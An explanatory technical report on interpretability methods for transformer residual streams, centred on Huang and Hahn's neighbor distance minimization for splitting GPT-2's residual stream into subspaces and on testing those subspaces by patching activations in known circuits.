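# Dividing a transformer's residual stream into subspaces and testing what each one means

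## The residual stream, and how directions, norms and subspaces are measured

The residual stream is the vector that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, keeps and updates for each piece of text it processes. The vector contains several hundred to several thousand numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, try to find subspaces or groups of similar vectors that each hold one kind of information, such as the current word, its position or the topic of the text. Several recent methods do this without labels, so nobody specifies in advance which kinds of information to look for. A person or another model inspects the resulting groups afterwards. The main question in this report is when such a group has one coherent meaning.

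### One running vector per token

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, the embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from the token's own position and earlier ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

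state after attention = state before the layer + attention update

state after the MLP = state after attention + MLP update

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives these equations in full, following Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Applying them layer by layer gives the state at any depth as the starting vector plus the sum of all updates so far, which is the form used in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026). A component is said to "read" from the stream when it takes the vector as input and "write" to it when it adds its output.

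The two equations give two natural points at which to record the vector. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) labels them "mid" (after attention) and "post" (after the MLP), and counts layers from 0. The vector recorded for one token at one of these points is called an activation. The number of entries in it, the dimension d, is the same at every layer. It is 768 in GPT-2 Small, 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

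### Norm, direction and distance

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²)

Dividing a vector by its norm leaves a vector of length 1, which records only the direction. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point opposite ways. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change it, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Euclidean distance, ‖u − v‖, is the straight-line distance between the vectors' endpoints, so it does depend on their lengths.

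Which vector is closest to a given one can depend on whether closeness is measured by cosine or by distance. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) have norms 5 and 50 and a dot product of 90 + 160 = 250, so their cosine is 250 / (5 × 50) = 1. Their difference is (27, 36), so they are 45 apart. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a lower cosine, 0.96, but are only about 1.4 apart.

One identity connects the two measures:

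‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos(u, v)

If u and v both have norm 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so ranking neighbors by distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine. When norms vary, the two rankings can be very different. A set of activations can form one tight group under cosine similarity while their norms differ tenfold. It is harder to tell whether the model uses that difference, partly because layer normalization rescales the stream to a standard size before a component reads it.

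### How large a cosine chance produces

To interpret a cosine of 0.3, we need to know what cosine unrelated vectors would have. For two random unit vectors in d dimensions, the cosine is centered on 0 and has a typical size of 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) explains why. Rotating both vectors together does not change the angle between them, so we can rotate them until the first lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d.

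This gives a typical size of about 0.18 for d = 32 and 0.04 for d = 768. In three dimensions, every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely, as *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) points out. According to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), more than 99.7% of random pairs fall within three times the typical size, or between −0.11 and 0.11 for d = 768 and between −0.53 and 0.53 for d = 32. The same cosine is therefore much weaker evidence in a small subspace than in the whole space. A cosine of 0.4 would be extremely unlikely between two random vectors of GPT-2's full width, but in 32 dimensions, the size of the smallest subspaces that Huang and Hahn use, about one random pair in fifty is at least that far from zero.

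Real activations typically point in more similar directions than the formula for random vectors predicts. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, computed the cosine between every pair of input embeddings in GPT-2 Small. The average was 0.27, about seven times the chance level, and half of all pairs fell between 0.23 and 0.30. An offset shared by all the vectors can produce this pattern. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions. Many researchers therefore subtract the average activation before they measure angles, which is called mean-centering.

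The choice of baseline affects how unusual a cosine looks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between what one layer adds to the stream and what the next layer adds, over roughly 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2 but not GPT-2, neighboring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, so each layer partly cancels the one before. With 4,096 dimensions, a cosine below −0.1 is six standard deviations from what random directions would give. When the baseline was instead pairs of vectors drawn independently from the layers' real outputs, a typical case of cancellation was only about three standard deviations out. The effect is still clear, and experiments that intervened on the layers gave it further support. It also qualifies the picture of a stream that only accumulates, because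 part of what a researcher finds at one layer may be gone after the next.

### Subspaces and rotations

A subspace of dimension k is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding k fixed directions. It is a line through the origin when k = 1 and a plane through the origin when k = 2. The subspace activation is the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, found by projecting the activation onto it. *Talking Heads* found that transformers write features into low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2.

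There is little reason to expect information in the residual stream to line up with individual entries. Cutting a list of 768 numbers into blocks (entries 1 to 32, entries 33 to 64, and so on) is therefore the easiest way to split the space, but it is unlikely to separate different kinds of information. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that every component reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix of learned weights, so one can rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get a network that computes the same function in different coordinates. They tested this on a small transformer whose normalization step they had altered to treat all directions alike. The rotation raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by less than the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

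Trained models depart from this ideal. In a typical layer of the 200-million-parameter model that Elhage and colleagues examined, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which should not happen if all coordinates were alike. They tentatively attributed this to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training. Models they trained with a rotated stream did not have these outliers in the stream and performed just as well, so the alignment of extreme values with particular coordinates looks like a by-product of training that the network does not need.

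Methods that split the space first multiply its vectors by an orthogonal matrix R, whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to one another (RᵀR = I). This rotates the space, and possibly mirrors it, but leaves every norm, distance and cosine unchanged. Multiplying by Rᵀ undoes it. For example, if the rows of R are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), then (3, 4) becomes (5, 0) and (30, 40) becomes (50, 0). The vectors are still 45 apart, but they now differ only in the first coordinate, because the first row of R points along the direction they share.

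For GPT-2 Small, R has 768 rows and 768 columns. After the rotation, we group the new coordinates into blocks whose sizes add up to 768. Each block is a subspace orthogonal to all the others, and together they form a partition of the whole space. The partition loses no information, and the squared norms of a vector's parts add up to the squared norm of the whole vector. Cosines don't add up this way. For example, (3, 4, 12, 0) and (3, 4, 0, 12) both have norm 13. If the first two coordinates form one subspace and the last two form another, the cosine between the vectors' parts is 1 in the first subspace and 0 in the second, while the cosine between the full vectors is only about 0.15. The main reason to look inside subspaces is that two activations can point in the same direction in one subspace and still have a low cosine overall.

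### Features as directions

Reading meaning from a direction usually assumes the linear representation hypothesis. As Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, the hypothesis has historically claimed that each thing a model represents, called a "feature", lies along a one-dimensional line, and that an activation is a sum of a few such features out of a great many. On this view, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) would be the same feature at two strengths. Engels and colleagues dispute the first claim because they found concepts, such as the days of the week, that take up more than one dimension. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that they rely on the hypothesis when they use cosine similarity to interpret subspaces, and that it may be untrue in some cases.

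A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at exact right angles, but far more that are nearly so, for instance with every pairwise cosine between −0.1 and 0.1 (angles of 84 to 96 degrees). Superposition means using such overlapping directions to store more features than there are dimensions. The overlap causes interference, which Huang and Hahn illustrate with five features in a plane. When one is active, a small network can recover it with little error, but two active at once may add up to something that looks like neither. Earlier work had identified sparsity, the rarity of each feature, as the condition that makes superposition workable. Huang and Hahn think mutual exclusiveness may be more fundamental. The previous word cannot be both "the" and "under", so features for the two can safely overlap, whereas features that often occur together are better kept at right angles. If models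 do store information this way, each family of mutually exclusive features would have its own subspace.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common tool for pulling superposed features apart. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on recorded activations. It has an encoder matrix E and a dictionary matrix D, and it rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ D · ReLU(E · x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a direction, the SAE feature, and each entry of ReLU(E · x) gives the amount of that feature in x. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for each feature in use, so that a dictionary with tens of thousands of columns describes any one activation with a few of them, usually fewer than 500.

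### Three procedures called clustering

The word "clustering" covers three procedures in this literature, and they produce different kinds of group.

One approach is to split the space into subspaces. Huang and Hahn's neighbor distance minimization (NDM) does this by searching for a rotation that gives each activation a close neighbor in every subspace. Each subspace is a block of the rotated coordinates, and every activation has a component in each block. A token can therefore be close to one set of tokens in a subspace for the current word and to a quite different set in a subspace for position.

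Another approach is to cluster the activations themselves. The online article *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* sorted nearly 25 million activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into 2,048 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest average, or centroid. The activations were first mean-centered and scaled to norm 1, so only direction counted. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each activation a probability of belonging to each of thousands of regions, and each region has a centroid and a small subspace for the variation around it. Clustering groups tokens by their whole activations, so two tokens that share a topic but differ in everything else may well end up in separate clusters, and their labels then won't show the shared topic.

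Engels and colleagues cluster feature directions, which are columns of an SAE dictionary, whereas the sorting methods cluster tokens. In the simplest version, they link any two columns whose cosine exceeds a threshold and treat each connected set as a cluster. The features in each cluster span a subspace. These subspaces are only roughly orthogonal to one another, and an activation has a part in one only if at least one of the cluster's features is active for it.

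What it means to interpret a cluster depends on the kind of cluster. For a subspace, the interpretation describes what varies along some coordinates across all tokens. For a set of sorted activations, it describes what certain tokens have in common. For a group of SAE features, it states what several learned directions describe together. The article on k-means requires a feature to correspond to a property that is both "interpretable to humans and useful to the model", and the same two requirements apply to groups of any of these kinds. The inputs behind a group should share something that a person can state, and changing the activation accordingly should change what the model does. A high cosine similarity alone doesn't show that a group meets either requirement.

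## Learning a partition by minimizing the distance to the nearest neighbor

Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) learns a partition of the residual stream from recorded activations alone. Huang and Hahn released it in August 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026. The method relies on a claim about how networks arrange features that cannot occur together, and on a way to detect that arrangement from the distances between activations.

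### Feature groups

Huang and Hahn expect mutually exclusive features to share a subspace and features that often occur together to be orthogonal. To make this precise, suppose that a model's features fall into groups, that at most one feature in each group is active at a time, and that which one is active doesn't depend on the other groups. Each activation is then a sum of at most one feature from each group.

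Huang and Hahn compare a group's subspace to a variable in a program, which has one value at a time. A variable that stores the subject of a sentence, for example, may be Alice or Bob but not both. They also consider the groups closely related to the multi-dimensional features of Engels and colleagues, since each would count as one.

Sparsity alone doesn't predict this layout, because it treats all features alike. The features for "New" as the previous word and "York" as the current word are both rare but often occur together, so under this account the network should keep them apart.

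Huang and Hahn checked the prediction in a small network that Anthropic researchers had used to study superposition in 2022. Its input x is a list of 40 numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the strength of one feature. The network compresses the list to 12 numbers and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each of the 40 columns of W is the direction of one feature in the 12-dimensional space, and b is a learned offset. Huang and Hahn divided the features into two groups of 20. Each group had a 25% chance of having no active feature; otherwise, one feature, picked at random, took a strength between 0 and 1. After training, 5.9% of the variance in the input remained unexplained. The dot products between feature directions were non-zero within each group and zero between the groups, and each group's 20 directions took up five dimensions.

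They then varied the groups, the number of dimensions and the share of inputs on which a group is inactive:

| Group sizes | Dimensions | Group inactive | Variance unexplained | Angles between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 12 | never | 0.028 | right angles |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 25% | 0.059 | right angles |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 50% | 0.028 | right angles |
| 20, 20 | 12 | 75% | 0.035 | some overlap |
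| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 10 | 25% | 0.166 | two groups overlap |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 12 | 25% | 0.066 | right angles |
| 5, 15, 5, 15 | 16 | 25% | 0.016 | right angles, also within groups |
| 80, 80 | 32 | 25% | 0.025 | right angles |
| 40, 80, 120, 160 | 64 | 25% | 0.033 | right angles |

The run with 0.059 has about twice the error of the runs on either side of it. Its two groups filled only 10 of the 12 dimensions, so training may have stopped at a suboptimal solution.

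The separation weakened when each group was active only 25% of the time. Both groups were then active on about 6% of inputs, compared with 56% in the original setting, so overlap between them rarely caused an error. The separation failed when four groups had to share 10 dimensions. The network gave the two small groups their own space and superposed the two groups of 15. A feature in a group of 15 occurs on 5% of inputs and a feature in a group of 5 on 15%, so errors on the larger groups' features add less to the loss.

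Both conditions probably occur in language models, which have limited room and represent many things that are absent from most text. If the toy model is a guide, we should expect clean right angles mainly between kinds of information that nearly every token has, such as the current word and its position. We also can't learn from the toy model whether a language model's features come in groups at all, because Huang and Hahn built the groups into the data.

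### From groups to distances

In the toy model, W gives the feature directions. In a language model, only the activations are available, so the method must identify the groups from some property of the activations.

Huang and Hahn explain their choice with a three-dimensional example. One group has three features that point in different directions in the horizontal plane (the x and y axes). Another group has two features on the vertical axis, z. Every activation is the sum of one horizontal feature and one vertical feature. If we split the space into the xy plane and the z axis, the activations' projections onto the plane fall on three lines, and each point has others close to it on the same line. If we split it into the xz plane and the y axis instead, the position along x depends on the horizontal feature and the position along z on the vertical one, so the projections onto the xz plane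 spread over an area and neighbors are farther apart.

The difference grows with the number of points. For 10,000 points scattered evenly along a line of length 1, the average distance to the nearest neighbor is about 0.00005. For the same number scattered over a square with sides of length 1, it is about 0.005, a hundred times as large.

NDM therefore looks for the rotation that makes these distances small in every subspace at once. Write hₙ for the nth of N activations, hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ for block s of the rotated vector Rhₙ, and n* for the activation that is nearest to n in that block. The objective is then:

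minimize over R: (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(hₙ⁽ˢ⁾, hₙ*⁽ˢ⁾), subject to RᵀR = I

The nearest activation can differ between blocks. Without the constraint, R could trivially reduce every distance by shrinking all the activations toward zero.

### The training procedure

The objective fixes R for given block sizes but doesn't determine the sizes themselves. NDM starts with many small blocks and merges those that remain dependent on each other. The measure of dependence is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable tells us about another, which is zero if they are independent. For GPT-2 Small the procedure runs as follows:

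1. R starts as the identity matrix, and the 768 coordinates form 24 blocks of 32.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of 128 activations and a much larger pool of candidates, and rotates them all with the current R.
3. For every activation in the batch, and separately in every block, it finds the nearest candidate.
4. It averages the distances to these neighbors over the batch and the blocks, and changes R slightly to reduce the average. A special parameterization keeps R orthogonal throughout.
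5. After an initial period without merging, it estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks at regular intervals and divides each estimate by the pair's combined dimension.
6. It merges the pairs with the highest values above a threshold. No block takes part in two merges at once, and the number of merges per round is at most an eighth of the number of blocks.
7. Training continues with the merged blocks and stops when no pair exceeds the threshold, or after 100,000 steps.

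A merge only reorders the rows of R, but it changes the search because a neighbor must now be close in both former blocks together. The gradient in step 4 covers only the distance to the neighbor already chosen and does not account for other candidates that a small change in R would bring closer. Huang and Hahn give this as one reason why the optimization is unusual and needs more study.

They divide by dimension because they treat it as a very rough stand-in for a block's entropy, which limits how much information two blocks can share. At their chosen threshold of 0.04, two 32-dimensional blocks merge if their estimated mutual information is above 2.56, or about 3.7 bits if the estimate is in nats, the estimator's usual unit. Blocks that NDM leaves separate can still share a fair amount of information.

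### Does a small neighbor distance mean independence?

Huang and Hahn give a second argument for the objective, which doesn't need feature groups. It uses total correlation, an extension of mutual information to more than two variables. If H stands for entropy, a measure of how spread out a random vector is, the total correlation of the subspace activations X₁, …, X_S is

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

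The total correlation is zero when the blocks are independent, and for two blocks it equals their mutual information. The last term, the entropy of the whole activation, is the same for every rotation, because multiplying a vector by a matrix R adds log |det R| to its entropy, and |det R| = 1 for an orthogonal matrix. A rotation that lowers the summed entropies of the blocks therefore lowers the total correlation by the same amount.

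The step from entropy to distance is less secure. Huang and Hahn rely on an estimator that Kozachenko and Leonenko published in 1987, and write it as

Ĥ(X) = (1/N) Σₙ log ε(n) + const

where ε(n) is twice the distance from point n to its kth nearest neighbor. The standard form has an additional factor, the dimension d of X:

Ĥ(X) = (d/N) Σₙ log ε(n) + const

The factor d comes from volume. A ball around a point that just reaches its kth nearest neighbor, at distance ε, contains roughly a share k/N of the data, and its volume is proportional to εᵈ. The density near the point is therefore roughly proportional to 1/εᵈ. Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density, which gives the term d log ε. Doubling the length of every 32-dimensional vector raises the entropy by 32 log 2. The standard estimate rises by the same amount, but the version without d rises by only log 2. The factor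 is missing from both the 2025 and 2026 versions of Huang and Hahn's paper.

Omitting the weights doesn't change which rotation is best while all blocks have the same size, because the weights are then a common factor. It can once merging has made the sizes unequal. Suppose a rotation lowers the average log distance by 0.10 in a block of 32 dimensions and raises it by 0.05 in a block of 128. The unweighted sum falls by 0.05, so the rotation looks like an improvement. But multiplying each change by its block's dimension gives −3.2 + 6.4, so the estimated total correlation rises by 3.2.

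NDM's loss omits both the factor and the logarithm. Within one block, using plain distances does limited harm. The average of the logarithms is never above the logarithm of the average, so reducing the average distance lowers an upper bound on the estimated entropy, though the estimate itself may still rise. For example, if two distances change from 1 and 9 to 4 and 4, their average falls from 5 to 4, but the average of their natural logarithms rises from 1.10 to 1.39. Later work in statistics gives plain distances more support by showing that, under certain conditions, their sum yields an estimate of a related quantity, the Rényi entropy of order 1 − 1/d. For 32 dimensions the order is 0.97, which is close to the order of 1 that gives ordinary entropy.

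The comparison between blocks is a bigger problem. Cutting all distances in a block of d dimensions by 1% lowers its estimated entropy by about 0.01 × d, but lowers the NDM loss in proportion to the distances. If all coordinates varied equally, distances in a block of 128 dimensions would be about twice those in a block of 32, so the larger block would have twice the weight in the loss, whereas its weight in total correlation would be four times as large. Real blocks also differ in variance. In the partition that Huang and Hahn report for layer 9 of GPT-2, two blocks of 32 dimensions have variances of about 4,800 and 300. If neighbor distances scale with the standard deviation of the data, the loss gives the high-variance block about four times the weight of the other, though the two should count equally.

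The loss is therefore best understood as a rough substitute for total correlation, and Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic. They report that adding the logarithm didn't help in early experiments, but they took it from an equation without d, so the properly weighted version appears to be untested. It may be worth trying, because when they trained with cosine similarity, they had to weight each block by its dimension. Without those weights, training improved the small subspaces and largely neglected the big ones.

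Measurements after training give more direct support. In all four GPT-2 layers that Huang and Hahn studied, the estimated mutual information between NDM's blocks was clearly lower than between blocks of the same sizes cut from the original coordinates. These measurements cover only pairs of blocks, and three blocks can be pairwise independent even when any two together determine the third. Low mutual information is also not always due to the method, since many blocks of the original coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B were already nearly independent before any rotation.

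Two facts can also be different to a person without being independent. For example, knowing which country a city is in tells you a lot about which continent it is in, and vice versa. Huang and Hahn expected that a model might not store the two facts in separate subspaces, and that NDM might merge them even if it did.

### Independent subspace analysis

Statisticians posed much the same problem about twenty years earlier. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers hidden signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from several microphones at a party, by assuming that the signals are independent. The usual first step is whitening, which transforms the data so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *ICA Using Spacings Estimates of Entropy* notes that only a search over rotations then remains. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) extends ICA to sources that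 are vectors. In the party example, each source would be a conversation whose speakers respond to each other but not to anyone else.

Póczos and Lőrincz (2005), in *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances*, solved this problem by estimating the entropies of multi-dimensional components from distances between nearest neighbors. Their argument is the same as the total-correlation argument for NDM, and they cite the same 1987 estimator. In the same year they published a version based on trees that connect the data points, *Independent Subspace Analysis Using Geodesic Spanning Trees*. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2007), in *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, reduced a harder problem to ISA, in which the signals to be separated are also mixed across time.

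NDM's merging step also has a precedent. Earlier ISA procedures assumed that the dimensions of the components were known. Szabó and Lőrincz (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'*, removed this requirement with a theorem that splits the task into running ordinary ICA to find one-dimensional components and then grouping those that depend on one another. NDM also groups small components by dependence, but it starts with 32-dimensional blocks and keeps adjusting the rotation after each merge.

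Huang and Hahn cite the entropy estimators but no work on ISA. They add the application to language models, with a search designed for hundreds of thousands of activations, and tests of whether the resulting subspaces mean anything.

Unlike the older methods, NDM doesn't whiten the data. Whitening can turn sources that lie at oblique angles into sources at right angles, so that a rotation is enough to separate them. Without whitening, NDM can separate two kinds of information only if the model already stores them at right angles. The feature-group argument therefore matters, even though the total-correlation argument seems to make it unnecessary. Huang and Hahn list this assumption of strong orthogonality as one possible reason why some of their subspaces have no clear interpretation.

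### Recovering known groups

The correct partition is known in the toy model, so NDM can be tested directly. If R is right, each block of the rotated space depends on the features of only one group. Huang and Hahn ran NDM on four of their toy networks, with the same settings each time and an initial block size of 2.

For the two groups of 20 in 12 dimensions, NDM ended with two blocks of 6 dimensions, each corresponding almost perfectly to one group. For the groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 in 12 dimensions, it ended with four blocks of 4, 4, 2 and 2 dimensions. One of the initial blocks in this run responded to all four groups before training, to two of them after 3,000 steps and eventually to only one. The blocks to merge were easy to identify, because the normalized mutual information was 0.55 and 0.49 for the two pairs that belonged together and below 0.03 for all other pairs. The merging threshold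 was 0.04.

The larger networks gave less exact results. Two equal groups of 80 features in 32 dimensions ended up in blocks of 18 and 14 dimensions. Four groups in 64 dimensions produced five blocks, of 18, 16, 16, 12 and 2 dimensions. Huang and Hahn attribute these errors to the rotation, not the merging, because R sometimes settled in a local minimum, where a block still mixed two groups and no small change reduced the loss. Longer training and different optimizer settings didn't help. It did help to take the block with the largest loss, choose a partner that also had a high loss and shared information with it, and scramble the two with a random rotation. This became less effective as the number of features and dimensions grew. It brought no benefit in preliminary runs on language models, so Huang and Hahn didn't use it there.

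In the toy runs, Huang and Hahn found that training worked well only when they searched for the nearest neighbor in a small pool of activations, so they used a pool of 4. They don't know why, and a larger pool distinguishes pure blocks from mixed ones much more clearly. In the network with two groups of 20, the average neighbor distance in a pool of 1,024 fell from 0.011 when blocks were still mixed to 0.004 when they were pure. In a pool of 4, it fell only from 0.212 to 0.194. In GPT-2, larger pools generally gave better results.

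These experiments show that NDM can recover a partition when one exists. Huang and Hahn ran it only on toy networks whose groups were clearly at right angles, so the tests don't show how it behaves when groups overlap, as they did in the network whose groups were usually inactive. A language model has no known correct partition to compare against, so such an overlap would be hard to distinguish from a local minimum.

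### Settings for language models

For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn trained a separate matrix for the residual stream after each of layers 4, 6, 8 and 9. The initial block size was 32, half the width of an attention head. They tried 24 combinations of settings: candidate pools of 16,384, 81,920 or 409,600 activations, four merging thresholds from 0.02 to 0.05, and merging every 4,000 or 8,000 steps.

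To compare the combinations of settings, the researchers used a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the effect of changing one piece of information is concentrated in one subspace. The average score ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. The best combination had the largest pool, the longer interval and a threshold of 0.04, and it divided the four layers into 11, 11, 12 and 13 subspaces. Layer 4 has two subspaces of 128 dimensions, two of 96, three of 64 and four of 32. The number of subspaces depends strongly on the threshold, so it is partly the researchers' choice and not simply a property of the model. With the other settings unchanged, every layer had 9 subspaces at a threshold of 0.02 and between 12 and 15 at 0.05.

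NDM is unsupervised in the sense that training R uses no labels, but Huang and Hahn chose among the 24 combinations with tests based on mechanisms that other researchers had already identified in GPT-2. Someone who applies NDM to a model without known mechanisms would have to choose the settings another way.

The size of the pool matters because close neighbors are rare in many dimensions. If activations filled a 32-dimensional block evenly, a pool 25 times as large would reduce the distance to the nearest neighbor by only about 10%, compared with 80% in two dimensions. With the threshold at 0.04 and the longer interval, the average score rose from 0.63 to 0.65 and then to 0.71 as the pool grew. Longer training usually helped too, but when computing time is fixed, a larger pool leaves less of it for training.

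The text used to collect activations had an even larger effect. Activations from MiniPile, a varied collection of documents, gave 0.71 at the largest pool, while those from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, gave 0.60 or 0.61. Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile's greater diversity explains the gap. Blocks that are independent in one collection of text can be dependent in another, so a partition depends on the data as well as the model.

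With the largest pool, training one matrix for GPT-2 Small took about two hours on a single H100 GPU. Training one for a single layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-2B, with initial blocks of 64 and 72 dimensions respectively, took about eight hours. Huang and Hahn think more computing power would give better partitions. They also think starting from smaller blocks could isolate variables with few possible values, such as sentiment, for which 32-dimensional blocks are too coarse.

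Huang and Hahn also tried other ways to find a partition. In a top-down approach, they split the space in two at several possible sizes, kept the split with the least mutual information, and repeated this within each part. This produces a tree of subspaces, but it took longer and did no better in preliminary tests. They also trained a neural network to estimate the mutual information between two blocks while changing R to reduce it, but this barely lowered the dependence. Making each block hard to reconstruct from the other worked somewhat better, but left more mutual information than the top-down version of NDM. The trials were brief, and Huang and Hahn think optimization difficulties may explain the failures.

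### Euclidean distance or cosine similarity in training

The distance in the objective could be Euclidean or could depend on the angle alone, for example 1 minus the cosine similarity. If features are directions, the angle seems the natural choice, since two activations with the same feature at different strengths would then be perfect neighbors. Huang and Hahn nevertheless found cosine similarity worse in the toy model, and in GPT-2 it gave similar or lower average scores:

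| Candidate pool | Merging threshold | Trained with cosine | Trained with Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 16,384 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 81,920 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 81,920 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 409,600 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 409,600 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The two are nearly equal except at the largest pool, where Euclidean distance leads by 0.06 and 0.03. Each figure is a single score with no range over repeated runs, so the lead could be partly chance.

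A likely reason for the weaker results with cosine similarity is how it handles inactive groups. In the toy model, 25% of inputs contain no feature from a given group. With the correct partition, the group's subspace activation is then exactly zero, and a zero vector has no direction. In a language model, the activation would more likely be a short vector of mostly noise. Cosine similarity weights the direction of that noise as heavily as the direction of a strong feature. Under Euclidean distance, short vectors are all close to one another, so they add little to the loss.

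Using Euclidean distance also lets norms influence the partition. Two subspace activations that point the same way are far apart if one is much longer than the other, and training can reduce the loss by adjusting R to change how that difference in length is divided among the blocks. Huang and Hahn then interpret the subspaces with cosine similarity, which ignores length. A difference in norm can therefore help shape a subspace but not show up when they interpret it, as in a GPT-2 subspace where nearly all activations point the same way.

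## Testing by intervention whether one subspace carries one variable

Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings using a score from interventions on GPT-2 Small. If a subspace works like a variable, replacing its value should change the model's output as changing that variable would, and replacing the values of the other subspaces should have little effect. GPT-2 Small suits this test because other researchers had already worked out, for two tasks, what information it moves between tokens and at which layers.

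### Replacing one subspace activation

Subspace patching needs two inputs that differ in one piece of information, a clean input and a corrupted one. It involves three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean input and record the output.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the activation h_crp at a chosen layer and token.
3. Run it on the clean input again. At the same layer and token, replace one block of the activation h_cln with the corrupted values, and let the model continue from there.

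The difference between the outputs of the first and third runs is the patching effect. The replacement itself works as follows for block s:

ĥ_cln = R h_cln and ĥ_crp = R h_crp

ĥ_patched = ĥ_cln, but with block s taken from ĥ_crp

h_patched = Rᵀ ĥ_patched

If Rₛ stands for the rows of R that belong to block s, this is the same as

h_patched = h_cln + RₛᵀRₛ(h_crp − h_cln)

For example, let the rows of R again be (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), with each row forming one block. A clean activation of (3, 4) becomes (5, 0) after rotation, and a corrupted activation of (2, 11) becomes (10, 5). Patching the corrupted first block into the clean activation gives (10, 0), which is (6, 8) in the original coordinates. Both original entries change, although the patch replaced only one rotated coordinate.

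### Five tests on two known circuits

Four of the tests use unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified the circuit, or set of components, that GPT-2 Small uses for it. The main components are attention heads, the units of an attention layer that each copy information from some tokens to others. The heads pass information along in four stages:

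1. At the token after a name, heads in layers up to 4 store that name as the previous token.
2. At the second "John", heads in layers up to 6 find the earlier "John" and store whether it was the first or second name in the sentence.
3. At the last token, "to", heads in layers 7 and 8 copy this position from the second "John", along with the name itself.
4. Later heads use the position and the name to avoid "John". They attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output.

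Huang and Hahn corrupt the sentence in two ways, each changing either the subject's position or its name, but not both. Swapping only the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The subject, which is the repeated name, is still John, but its first occurrence has moved. Swapping all the names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The subject is now Mary, but its first occurrence is still in second place.

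The remaining test uses a circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien described in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 should prefer endings above 32. The corrupted sentence changes the starting year to 1701, so almost any ending would be valid.

| Test | Information changed | Place of the patch | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | previous token | after layer 4, at the tokens that follow the first two names | first two names swapped |
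| 2 | subject's position | after layer 6, at the second "John" | first two names swapped |
| 3 | subject's position | after layer 8, at the last token | first two names swapped |
| 4 | subject's name | after layer 8, at the last token | all names swapped |
| 5 | last two digits of the starting year | after layer 9, at the last token | year ends in 01 |

The timing of each patch matters. In the IOI tests, the patch comes after every head that writes the information has finished and before any head that needs it has read it. If Huang and Hahn patched the previous token after layer 3, a head in layer 4 could write the original value back, and if they patched it after layer 5, some heads would already have read the original. In test 5, the writing and reading overlap, because attention heads deliver the year in layers 5 to 9 while MLPs use it in layers 8 to 11. Two of those MLPs have already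 run when the patch takes place.
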